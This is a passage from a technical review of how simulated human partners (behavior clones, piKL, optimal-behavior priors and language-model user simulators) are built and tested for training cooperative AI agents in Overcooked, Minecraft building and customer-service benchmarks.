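4. Train an AI as a best response to the finished human model, again in randomly drawn kitchens.

Self-play needs no people, so step 1 could use about 600 million time steps across about 1.5 million kitchens, while step 3 used 32,000 time steps. One variant trains only the last layer during step 3. If the earlier layers already represent what matters in a kitchen, the last layer only has to learn how people's choices differ from good play.

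The approach resembles the one by Hu and colleagues described earlier, but they started with a clone and used search to make it more competent. This approach starts from competence, which enough human data could in principle override. The model has no memory, so unlike the policy distribution, it does not adapt to individual players.

No real people took part in the study. The "human" games came from a program that picks the nearest useful task and plans a path to it, but waits with 50% probability at every step. Yang and colleagues simulated the person so they could compare each model with the ground truth. The program played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and the researchers tested the models in five others, chosen to range from easy to hard. The table shows how well each human model predicted the program's actions and how well the model performed when paired with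 a copy of itself.

| Human model | Cross-entropy in training | Cross-entropy in new kitchens | Soups in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 1.34 | 1.60 | None |
| Optimal behavior prior | 1.09 | 1.70 | Much closer to the program's own number |
| Optimal behavior prior, frozen layers | 1.23 | 1.61 | Same, with an advantage in harder kitchens |

The prior greatly improved what the model could do but did not change its prediction score. Half of all actions were waits, and the plain clone learned to predict even more. That is an easy way to lower cross-entropy, but two such clones together never finish a soup. The models with the prior were closer to the true rate of waiting.

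The scores are also poor in absolute terms. A model that ignored the kitchen and always gave waiting 50% and the other five actions 10% each would score 1.50 on this program, which is better than all three. Networks trained on games from the test kitchen itself scored 1.10 without the prior and 1.12 with it. So far, then, there is little evidence that the optimal behavior prior is useful for prediction. Its advantage is that it produces a simulated partner that can cook in a kitchen the human data doesn't cover.

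The plain clone delivered nothing. Carroll and colleagues' clones could cook, but they had 64 hand-picked inputs and each worked in only one kitchen. Yang and colleagues gave their networks the whole kitchen as 910 numbers, because it would be hard to hand-pick inputs that suit every floor plan.

### Better teammates for a slow but sensible partner

The same program then served as the AI's partner in the team tests. AIs trained with either version of the prior scored highest in almost all five new kitchens, sometimes by a slim margin. The AI trained through self-play came next. It often forced the partner to change course, while the AIs trained with the prior stayed out of the way. The AI trained with the plain clone did worse than the self-play AI, so a bad enough human model can be worse than assuming the partner is optimal.

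Yang and colleagues also trained specialist AIs, each for a single test kitchen, with a human model based on data from that kitchen. In most cases, the AI trained across many kitchens matched or beat these specialists without having seen the test kitchen. Variety in training seems to have helped reinforcement learning find better strategies.

The choice of simulated person favors the method, however. The program plays sensibly but pauses a lot, so a model that starts from good play only has to learn the pauses. Yang and colleagues reply that the program scores far below the optimum and so gives their method no special advantage. That slightly misses the point, because the concern is how the program falls short, and slowness is about the easiest fault to add to a good player. They also tried two other programs that also made random errors in choosing tasks and moving, and report similar results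 from preliminary experiments. None of the three has a habit like always carrying onions around a counter instead of passing them across it. Such habits would be a harder test of whether a small amount of data can pull the model away from optimal play.

### Does a clone make a fair test partner?

Laidlaw and Dragan's team tests have a different problem. Their proxy is a clone with the same gaps as the clone used to train their strongest competitor. If nobody in the recordings left plates on the counters, neither clone will do it often, so the test won't detect an AI that can't cope with plates. As in Carroll and colleagues' study, the similarity between the two clones may also inflate the score of the AI trained with one of them.

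Knott and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained AIs with 20 clones, with 20 structured planners, or with ten of each. AIs trained with the mixed group earned a significantly higher average reward than those trained with clones alone, but did about equally well on hand-written tests of unusual situations. Knott and colleagues measured average reward with partners that were also ten clones and ten planners, and they think this is the most likely reason for the gain.

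Two clones are not interchangeable, though. Carroll and colleagues built a planning agent that worked well when its human model was the exact proxy, but got stuck in loops with the proxy when its human model was the other clone. Their learning agents also scored higher after training with the proxy than with the other clone. So the test does measure some ability to deal with a new, though closely related, partner.

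Most importantly, proxies should lead to the same conclusions as people, and in Carroll and colleagues' study they mostly did. The AI trained with a clone did better than the one trained by self-play when paired with the proxy, and also, by a smaller margin, when paired with 60 human participants. Laidlaw and Dragan cite this agreement as their reason for relying on a proxy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *ZSC-Eval*, ranking five training methods by how well the resulting AIs scored with people and with a cloned proxy. Four train the AI with a varied group of artificial partners, and the fifth is plain self-play. A rank of 1 is best.

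| Method | Coordination Ring, people | Coordination Ring, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Counter Circuit, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP (partners with hidden preferences) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| MEP (partners pushed to differ) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FCP (partners of different skill) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| COLE (an evolving group) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.90 in Coordination Ring and 0.60 in Counter Circuit. With only five methods, two random orders would reach 0.60 or more about 17% of the time, so 0.60 is weak evidence of agreement. The proxy correctly ranked self-play last in both kitchens, but in Counter Circuit it ranked the best method third and the third-best first. A proxy seems able to identify a bad method but not to choose among good ones, and the differences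 Laidlaw and Dragan report between the clone and the policy distribution are small, like those among the good methods.

This comparison also leaves out the case that matters most here, because none of the five methods trains with a clone. If proxies inflate the scores of clone-trained AIs, these correlations wouldn't show it. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* doesn't use proxy scores for clone-trained AIs, on the grounds that these AIs can easily exploit the measure. It used a proxy only for AIs trained with artificial partners, and its method was an improvement with both the proxy and 80 real participants.

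A good stand-in may not require human recordings. Wang and colleagues also built test partners by rewarding artificial cooks for particular behaviors, such as picking up dishes, on top of the normal reward for soup, and then selected partners that call for different responses from the AI. The rankings with these partners correlated with the human rankings at 0.90 in Coordination Ring and 1.00 in Counter Circuit. Ordinary self-play agents were much worse test partners, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.10. Designers must still list the behaviors that matter, and the evidence comes from the same two kitchens and five methods.

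### What the clones leave out

Clones vary less than the people they copy, which is one reason the proxies are limited. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) confirmed the difference in variety by comparing cloned and human games in three kitchens. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) attributes the proxy's limited ability to the small amount and uneven quality of the human data, so it also tests with expert artificial partners.

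The recordings may be part of the problem. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that clones trained on human Overcooked games stay in one place most of the time, and suggests that the game ran too fast for the players to react. Yang and colleagues also attribute the high share of waiting to the game's speed. If they are right, a proxy partly imitates the reaction times of people using a web page in 2019, and an AI that does well with it may just be good at working around a partner who rarely moves. Laidlaw and Dragan's clones could get stuck even more easily, since they had no rule for getting unstuck.

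Proxies also don't adapt, so they can understate how well people would do with a self-play agent or any other AI with rigid but learnable habits. An AI trained with the policy distribution might instead gain from real players' consistency. The proxy scores don't show which effect is larger, so although the policy distribution and the clone nearly tied, either could do better with people.

Even a reliable gain in Overcooked could have come from either the realistic human model or the variety of states the AI saw in training. Both methods give the AI a competent partner who acts in many different ways, which takes the AI into many different states. *OvercookedV2* found that mixing such states into training removes most of the failures with unfamiliar partners in the original game. Carroll and colleagues had considered the same explanation for their own results but thought it unlikely, because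 training with a group of artificial partners, which should also have exposed the AI to more states, had not solved the problem. The later finding makes it more plausible. Neither Laidlaw and Dragan nor Yang and colleagues tested an AI trained on equally varied states but without a realistic human model, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

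## Team performance with real participants

The most direct test of a human model is to train an AI with it, pair that AI with people and measure how much the team gets done. Carroll and colleagues did this in Overcooked with three AIs, all trained with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but with different practice partners. The self-play AI practiced with a copy of itself. The second AI came from population-based training, in which three networks practice with one another. This method regularly replaces the weakest network with a copy of the strongest that has slightly different training settings. The third AI practiced with a clone of human play. Each AI was trained in only one kitchen.

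In most kitchens, an AI that trained with a competent clone from the start let the clone do the cooking and never learned to play well itself. The researchers therefore started with self-play and then phased the clone in. This was unnecessary only in the Forced Coordination kitchen, because neither cook can score there without the other.

### Proxy tests and the planner that looped

Carroll and colleagues first paired the AIs with the human proxy for games of 400 steps. The self-play and population-trained AIs scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even a plain clone, which only imitates people, in the same role. The clone-trained AI scored much higher with the proxy.

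Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy is a weaker cook than a trained AI. To find out how much, the researchers trained another AI directly with the proxy. Its score is a rough upper limit for any AI paired with the proxy. It was far above the self-play AI's score, so the proxy's weakness explains only part of the drop. The clone-trained AI came closer to the limit than the self-play AI did.

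They also tested planners in the two kitchens where the computation was feasible. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step and planned again after each move by its partner. It did very well when paired with itself and badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved without delay. Another planner, mentioned earlier, computed a best response to a given human model. It did well when that model was the proxy itself, but when the model was the other clone, it got stuck in loops that often lasted for the rest of the game.

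The loops arose partly because the researchers made the planner and the clones deterministic to keep the search manageable, so each always did the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the model predicts that the partner will pass on the left, but the partner steps right and blocks the way. Both back off, end up where they started and make the same choices again. A little randomness would probably have broken many of these loops. The harm from a slightly wrong human model can also depend on the method that uses it. The learning AI used an equally imperfect clone without failing like this, perhaps because its practice partner sometimes did unexpected things.

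### The study of 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with one of the three AIs. People scored highest with the clone-trained AI in three kitchens, and it roughly tied with the better of the other two AIs in the remaining kitchens. In some kitchens, people scored significantly higher with it than pairs of people did.

The type of AI significantly affected the score (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained AI scored significantly higher than both the self-play AI (p = .01) and the population-trained AI (p < .01). Its lead was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably in part because people learned to work around the other AIs' habits.

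The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The researchers left out 41 games, some because they were broken and many because the participants hardly tried to cook and mainly watched the AI or got in its way. Real users may also test an AI's limits. With those uncooperative games included, F(2,250) was 4.10, and the advantage over the self-play AI was no longer quite significant (p = .06). The paper gives p < .01 for this F value, but the correct p-value is about .02. The main test also treated several games by the same person as independent, as its 224 error degrees of freedom show, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

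Still, the AIs' behavior in the games is consistent with the human model having helped. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play AI used only the top pot, and would wait there for the person to deliver the soup while the person was filling the bottom pot. The clone-trained AI used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained AIs usually stuck to one direction of travel for each part of the job and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained AI tended to follow the person's choice of route when it carried onions.

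The clones also predicted the participants' actions much better than the self-play and population-trained networks. Training with the clone brought little or no benefit in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the poor model was the reason, but with only five kitchens this is a guess.

### A rival explanation: more varied practice

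A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may have helped only by taking the AI into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely.

One of their reasons was that population-based training hadn't helped, but this is weak evidence because three networks that constantly practice together may all settle on the same habits. Their stronger reason was that the planner that expected an ideal partner still did badly, even though a planner can work out what to do in any situation. So a wrong expectation about the partner can do harm even when the AI can handle unfamiliar situations. But this doesn't show how much of the learning AI's gain came from better expectations.

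As a follow-up experiment, they proposed training a single self-play AI to work in arbitrary kitchens. Such an AI couldn't rely on a habit that suits only one floor plan, and it might learn general habits that people share. If it did well with people, this training could provide much of the benefit of a human model without human data.

### Training with artificial populations

Before anyone reported that experiment, Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied the partners instead of the kitchens. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains a group of self-play agents separately and saves copies of each partway through training. It then trains a new AI as a best response to all the agents and their saved copies. Agents that start from different random weights tend to develop different conventions, and the early copies stand in for less skilled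 partners.

The AI trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher with people than AIs trained by self-play, by ordinary population training or with a human clone, and people strongly preferred it. Ordinary population training also used several partners, so the number of partners can't be the whole explanation. In Fictitious Co-Play, the partners never practice with one another, so they can't converge on one convention, and some are weak players by design.

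This result is evidence against training with a clone as Carroll and colleagues did it. It doesn't show that human data is useless, because the two methods differ in both where the partners come from and how varied they are. A clone fitted to a few games represents a narrow range of play. A fairer test of human data would compare an artificial population with an equally varied population based on people.

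Artificial populations also miss some human preferences. Every self-play agent in Fictitious Co-Play tries to maximize the game's reward, but some people want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra steps. Agents trained for reward make only onion soup, however many of them there are. A person who dislikes onions may still want to make tomato soup, and in the example, the AI ruins this person's plan. The paper proposes adding partners with other preferences, even preferences that lower the reward.

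*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* combines the two sources of partners. Its generative model can first learn from simulated agents and then train further on a small amount of human data. The human data then has to correct the range of playing styles the model has already learned, instead of supplying all of them. The optimal behavior prior of Yang and colleagues is similar, but it starts from one good player instead of a varied population.

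### Varied kitchens, blocked paths and larger teams

In 2025, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* reported an experiment very close to the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained a single AI by self-play across kitchens drawn from about 10^17 possible floor plans. When paired with people, it scored higher than an AI trained with a population of partners, and participants rated it above the best existing methods. Self-play had done badly with a single kitchen but worked much better with varied kitchens, without any model of people. This supports the rival explanation, at least for Overcooked.

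But training in varied kitchens doesn't prevent all private conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in a simple game where two players earn a reward if they both go to the same one of two places. An AI trained by self-play on many different pairs of places handled new places well, but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the places and the partner were new, an AI trained with varied places and varied partners scored about twice as much as the self-play AI.

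They then tested six AIs with 73 human partners in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. The AI trained with both kinds of variety scored significantly higher than the other five in both kitchens, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the others had trained specifically for each one. More varied partners alone can't explain its success, because its training partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how much partners' actions differ across the five standard kitchens, while those of the three other AIs measured scored 0.31 to 0.43.

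*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* gets variety from one kitchen by penalizing the practice partners for coming near certain states. A partner that has to avoid one corner learns another way of doing the job. If the method blocked something essential, such as picking up plates, the partner would become useless. So as training goes on, the method chooses a state s less often the more reward is lost by blocking it:

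P(s) ∝ exp(−β · ΔV(s))

Here ΔV(s) is the drop in expected reward when s is blocked, and β rises from 0 to 1 during training.

The paper's tests between AIs show how strong private conventions can be. In Coordination Ring, a self-play AI averaged 287 points with itself and 41 with an AI trained the same way from different random weights. The state-blocking AI scored 333 and 316 in the same two pairings. With 40 real participants, it also came first in all five kitchens, and people collided with it less often per soup than with any other AI. The researchers tuned their own method for each kitchen but used the published versions of its rivals, so its lead may be somewhat inflated.

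These 2026 studies differ on how well the AI trained by self-play in varied kitchens compares with Fictitious Co-Play, and the result depends on the kitchen. In the state-blocking paper's tests between AIs, Fictitious Co-Play scored 107 in Counter Circuit, while the varied-kitchen AI scored 52. In Coordination Ring, Fictitious Co-Play scored 166 and the varied-kitchen AI scored 175.

Variety among practice partners is less useful if none of them has found a good way to cooperate. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) studied kitchens where a team must pass ingredients along a chain before it gets any reward. Agents with ordinary training struggled to find even a simple assembly line for three cooks. The paper's method rewards practice partners for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. It then trains the AI to recognize which practice team the current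 game resembles and to steer play toward that of the better teams.

Their study had 30 participants. Ten played alone with an AI, and the other 20 played in pairs, with each pair joining an AI to make a team of three. The new method did significantly better than both alternatives in two of the six settings, and the table shows the average scores for those two.

| Training method | Ingredient chain, one person | Forced Coordination, two people |
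|---|---|---|
| Influence and steering | 251.4 | 479.1 |
| Partners pushed to differ (MEP) | 217.0 | 435.1 |
| Generated partners (GAMMA) | 173.7 | 423.0 |

The study had only ten people or pairs in each group, so it could easily have missed real differences in the other four settings. The game waited until everyone had chosen an action, so nobody had to react quickly. This removes one likely reason people stood still so much in the 2019 recordings, but makes the scores hard to compare with those from real-time games.

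These results show that an AI can become a good Overcooked partner without human data. Whether human data would help further is still open, because none of the three 2026 studies with people lists an AI trained against an ordinary human clone among its comparisons.

Another 2026 study suggests that planning helps an AI teammate even when it has many human recordings to learn from. In Kang and colleagues' furniture-moving task, the AI learned from more than 1,000 recorded games. A diffusion clone acting as the teammate completed 39% of deliveries with real people. Adding the more varied training data and the prediction step described earlier, which also anticipates the partner's next action, raised this to 65%.

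The 32 participants compared only the complete method with the plain clone, so the gain can't be attributed to partner prediction alone. A separate test between AIs comes closer to isolating its effect. On objects with unfamiliar shapes and weights, the completion rate was 42% when the AI simulated both agents and 32% when it simulated only one.

### When the AI doesn't know the goal

An Overcooked AI is given the team's goal, so it can be useful even with a poor model of its human partner. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does, and it can do better by choosing actions that will still be useful if its first guess is wrong.

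In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the goal is to build a Minecraft house inside a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces. A correct change earns 1 point, and a change that moves the grid further from the design loses 1. If the assistant is 70% sure that a wall continues into the next space and 30% sure that the space should stay empty, adding a block there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40% confidence, the average would be −0.2, so the assistant should wait or work elsewhere. The assistant needs to know little about the design for some jobs, such as digging the foundation, but a lot to add decorations.

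Standard reinforcement learning failed to train an assistant to help build the house. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes to the house are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing because building loses points. An assistant trained with PPO built none of the house, and only 7% after extensive adjustments to the method.

AssistanceZero, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues developed, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A network with a memory of the game so far produces four outputs:

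- the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- an estimate of how much reward is still to come
- a first suggestion for the assistant's own action

A tree search then simulates possible sequences of actions. It draws the person's moves from the second output and scores the results with the first. The assistant practices with a simulated builder, whose true goal and actions provide the training data for the network.

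With a cloned builder as its partner, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the builder placed or broke from 200 to 158. After training, the network did just as well without the search, so the extra computation during a game doesn't explain its performance.

The human model determines both which situations come up during training and what the assistant learns to infer from each action. If simulated builders always started with the roof, the assistant would learn to read a real person's first blocks as part of a roof.

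### piKL: a clone that also looks for reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' preferred human model uses piKL, which comes from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. From a clone's probabilities π_BC(a) and the actions' estimated values Q(a), it finds the probabilities P(a) that maximize

Σ P(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / π_BC(a))

The first sum is the average value of the chosen action. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P has moved from the clone, which is zero when the two are the same. The solution is the rule, given earlier, that Hu and colleagues used in Hanabi:

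P(a) ∝ π_BC(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Boltzmann rationality and behavior cloning are both special cases of piKL. If the clone gives every action the same probability, that probability cancels out and piKL becomes Boltzmann choice with β = 1/λ. If λ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every action and piKL reproduces the clone. If λ is very small, piKL picks the most valuable action among those to which the clone gives nonzero probability.

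Suppose a builder can place a useful block, walk or stand still. Placing the block is worth 1 point more than the other two, which are equally good. People place the block 20% of the time, walk 30% and stand still 50%.

| Model | Place block | Walk | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| piKL, λ = 10 | 22% | 29% | 49% |
| piKL, λ = 1 | 40% | 22% | 37% |
| piKL, λ = 0.25 | 93% | 3% | 4% |
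| Uniform clone, λ = 1 (Boltzmann) | 58% | 21% | 21% |

Standing still and walking have the same value, so with the human clone, standing still remains 5/3 times as likely as walking at every λ. A Boltzmann model assigns the two actions equal probability, so it can't represent the habit of standing still that caused problems for it in Overcooked.

The clone can also reproduce conventions that are unrelated to value. Hu and colleagues kept the original clone in the formula for every round of improvement so that the final model would stay close to how people play.

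In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the same formula with a tree search guided by the clone. One of the search's settings serves as λ, and higher values keep the model closer to the clone.

### Eight models of the same builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were networks that learned to build alone by maximizing reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Three were clones trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. One clone used the nine sessions in which people built alone, another used the nine with an expert assistant, and the third used all 18. The last three models each added piKL to one of the clones. The table shows how well each model predicted people and how much of a house it completed on its own.

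| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with assistant | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
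| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted them very badly. The clones predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors compounded. piKL predicted people slightly worse than the clones did and built at nearly the same speed as people. More training data seems to have helped the clones more than data from the matching situation, since the clone trained on all the sessions predicted people best both with and without an assistant.

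The match in speed is partly due to tuning. The researchers tried three values of the search setting and chose the middle one because it gave fairly low cross-entropy and matched people's pace. The lowest value gave a cross-entropy of 2.28, with 82% of the house finished in ten minutes. The highest gave 1.91 and 65%, and the chosen value gave 1.98 and 75%. People finished 80%.

The reward-based models don't seem to have been tuned to resemble people in the same way. PPO's randomness came from a bonus for varied actions, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 0.03, and they don't report fitting it to people. Taken at face value, 0.03 corresponds to a β of about 33, so the model would almost never make a mistake that loses a whole point. AlphaZero's training also included a penalty of 0.2 for every step spent doing nothing, to encourage exploration. That suits a network that has to learn to build,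 but not necessarily a model of people, who may pause to look at the blueprint.

The score of 12.23 also shows that PPO's randomness was a poor match for people's. The game has over 20,000 actions, most of them unavailable at any given moment. Giving every action the same probability would score about 10, which is better than PPO. Like Laidlaw and Dragan's Overcooked tests, this comparison shows that near-optimal players are bad models of people, but it doesn't show how well a Boltzmann model with a fitted β would do.

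A fitted model would probably still lose to the clones. Suppose 20 missing blocks are within reach and equally useful. A Boltzmann model has to give each the same probability, at most 5%, so its cross-entropy on that step is at least 3.0 whatever β is. A clone can do better by learning that people usually continue the row they have just started.

### Which comparison isolates the human model?

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The task and learning method stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the human model used in training. Assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. A plain clone had the best cross-entropy, so choosing a model by that measure alone would not have selected piKL.

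However, all the test partners were simulated. Six of the eight were clones or piKL models based on the same five people, which favors assistants trained with a model of that kind. The test provides little evidence about builders with different habits.

The researchers then tested two AI assistants with 16 people. One was trained with the piKL model based on all the sessions. The other, built for comparison, learned by imitation, first from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the goal hidden, and then from the recorded actions of the human expert who had assisted in nine sessions. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice, then once alone, once with each AI assistant and once with a human expert, in varying order. Participants didn't know which assistant was which.

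| Assistant | Average helpfulness, out of 5 | 90% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it would remove the rest of the extra row.

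This is good evidence that the complete method helps people, but it doesn't show how much the human model contributed, because the two AI assistants differed in almost every way. One copied an expert from a handful of sessions, while the other practiced at length with a simulated builder, estimated the goal and learned from a tree search. The human model, built from 18 recorded sessions, made unlimited practice possible, but a plain clone could have done that too. To measure what piKL adds for real users, researchers would have to give people two AssistanceZero assistants that differ only in the human model they trained with.

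## Language models as models of people

A language model learns to predict text, and much of that text records what people said and did, so it can serve as a model of people even in situations where nobody has collected data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, treat a user much like a website or a computer terminal. In each case, the model receives the current state and the AI's action and predicts the response. With a user, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the assistant's latest message, and the prediction is the user's reply.

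Researchers can get these predictions by prompting an existing model. They tell it to play a user, describe the user's goal and perhaps their personality, and ask for the next message. They can also train the model further on real conversations, computing the loss only on the users' messages. This is behavior cloning with words as actions. Centaur, the model of choices in psychology experiments, was made with this kind of further training.

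Prompting changes the old trade-off between assumptions and data, because a prompted language model needs neither an assumed decision process nor recordings of people doing the task. It has learned from its training text, for example, that people with canceled flights get angry and that people returning a vacuum cleaner often can't find the order number.

Language models also have their own inductive bias. Most of the models that researchers prompt have had extra training to be helpful assistants, which biases them toward being more patient, polite and thorough than many users are. Nobody chose this bias as a theory of people, and no single parameter like β controls it. Training on real users' messages can weaken it, but then the model again depends on having relevant data.

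### Simulated customers compared with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how far simulated users differ from people. They used τ-bench, which tests an AI agent on customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, normally with a language model playing the customer. They gave the same 165 tasks to 31 simulators and to 451 people, who played the customers in three separate batches. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

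Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare behavior: communication style, how customers give out information, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each of these averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

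100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o scores 47.6 on politeness. The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. The last score compares how the simulator and people rate the agent in a survey after the conversation.

The table shows the scores for some of the simulators. The top row shows how well the batches of people match each other.

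| Customer | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reactions | Success rate | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| UserLM-8B, trained on real users' messages | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
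| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators, and it was still far below people.

The simulators were too cooperative and too alike. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and a postal code, and later couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Some people called the agent's behavior ridiculous or repeated themselves, while simulators tended to apologize and suggest something else.

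Testing with simulators makes the agent look better than it is. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. A company that tested only with the easiest simulator would expect 22% of requests to fail, but 36% failed with people.

More capable models were not reliably more faithful. The index rose with general ability among OpenAI's GPT models, but not in the other families. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as well as the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash on success rates and ratings, but far worse on most behavioral scores. A likely reason is that assistant training never rewards a model for being vague, impatient or hard to help, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

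The index may also exaggerate some differences, because its formula heavily penalizes small gaps in rare behaviors. In a smaller test with 50 tasks, people asked clarifying questions in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini in none. That gives a score of zero, the same as if people had asked them in every message. The index also captures little of the variety among people, because it compares averages. If half of all customers wrote two words and half wrote twenty, a simulator that always wrote eleven would match the average length even though no customer wrote messages of that length.

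In the same small test, the researchers tried to improve GPT-5-mini's simulation of people by prompting it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated it as more human-like by over half the length of the scale. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score could not replace people's judgment either, since people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures.

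### Customers who can walk away

The people in this study were playing assigned roles, so someone told to return an air purifier couldn't decide that it wasn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer went on to pay in 793 of these conversations.

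Chen stopped each sampled conversation at several points and gave a language model the conversation so far and the customer's profile. The model wrote the customer's next message. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale of 0 (resisting), 1 (exploring), 2 (engaging), 3 (considering) and 4 (deciding to buy). Both messages followed the same conversation, so differences between real and simulated messages could not build up from one point to the next.

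The simulator overstated interest by an average of 0.40 of a stage for customers who never bought, but by only 0.09 for those who did. For the non-buyers, 13.5% of its messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real customers' messages, and 40.1% showed a customer considering a purchase, compared with 21.9%. Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or curt. The error for non-buyers fell to 0.10, but the simulator now understated buyers' interest by 0.19. The gap between the groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

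That conclusion is doubtful, because the groups depend on whether customers later bought. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of all customers are resisting (stage 0) and never buy, while the other half are considering (stage 3) and do buy. A simulator with exactly the right probabilities would produce each response half the time, for an average stage of 1.5. It would therefore look 1.5 stages too keen compared with the non-buyers and 1.5 stages too reluctant compared with the buyers.

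An accurate simulator's errors should cancel out when each group is weighted by its real share, 72% non-buyers and 28% buyers. With this weighting, the original simulator overstated interest in buying by an average of 0.31 of a stage, and the instructed one by only 0.02. By this test, the instruction mostly worked, though a correct average doesn't guarantee that the simulator responds correctly in each situation.

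Chen also found that 45% of real customers were considering a purchase after a sales pitch, compared with 75% of customers played by the original simulator. This result doesn't depend on the two groups. An agent trained on these simulated customers with reinforcement learning would greatly overestimate how well pitching works and learn to pitch more.

### Training an assistant with simulated users

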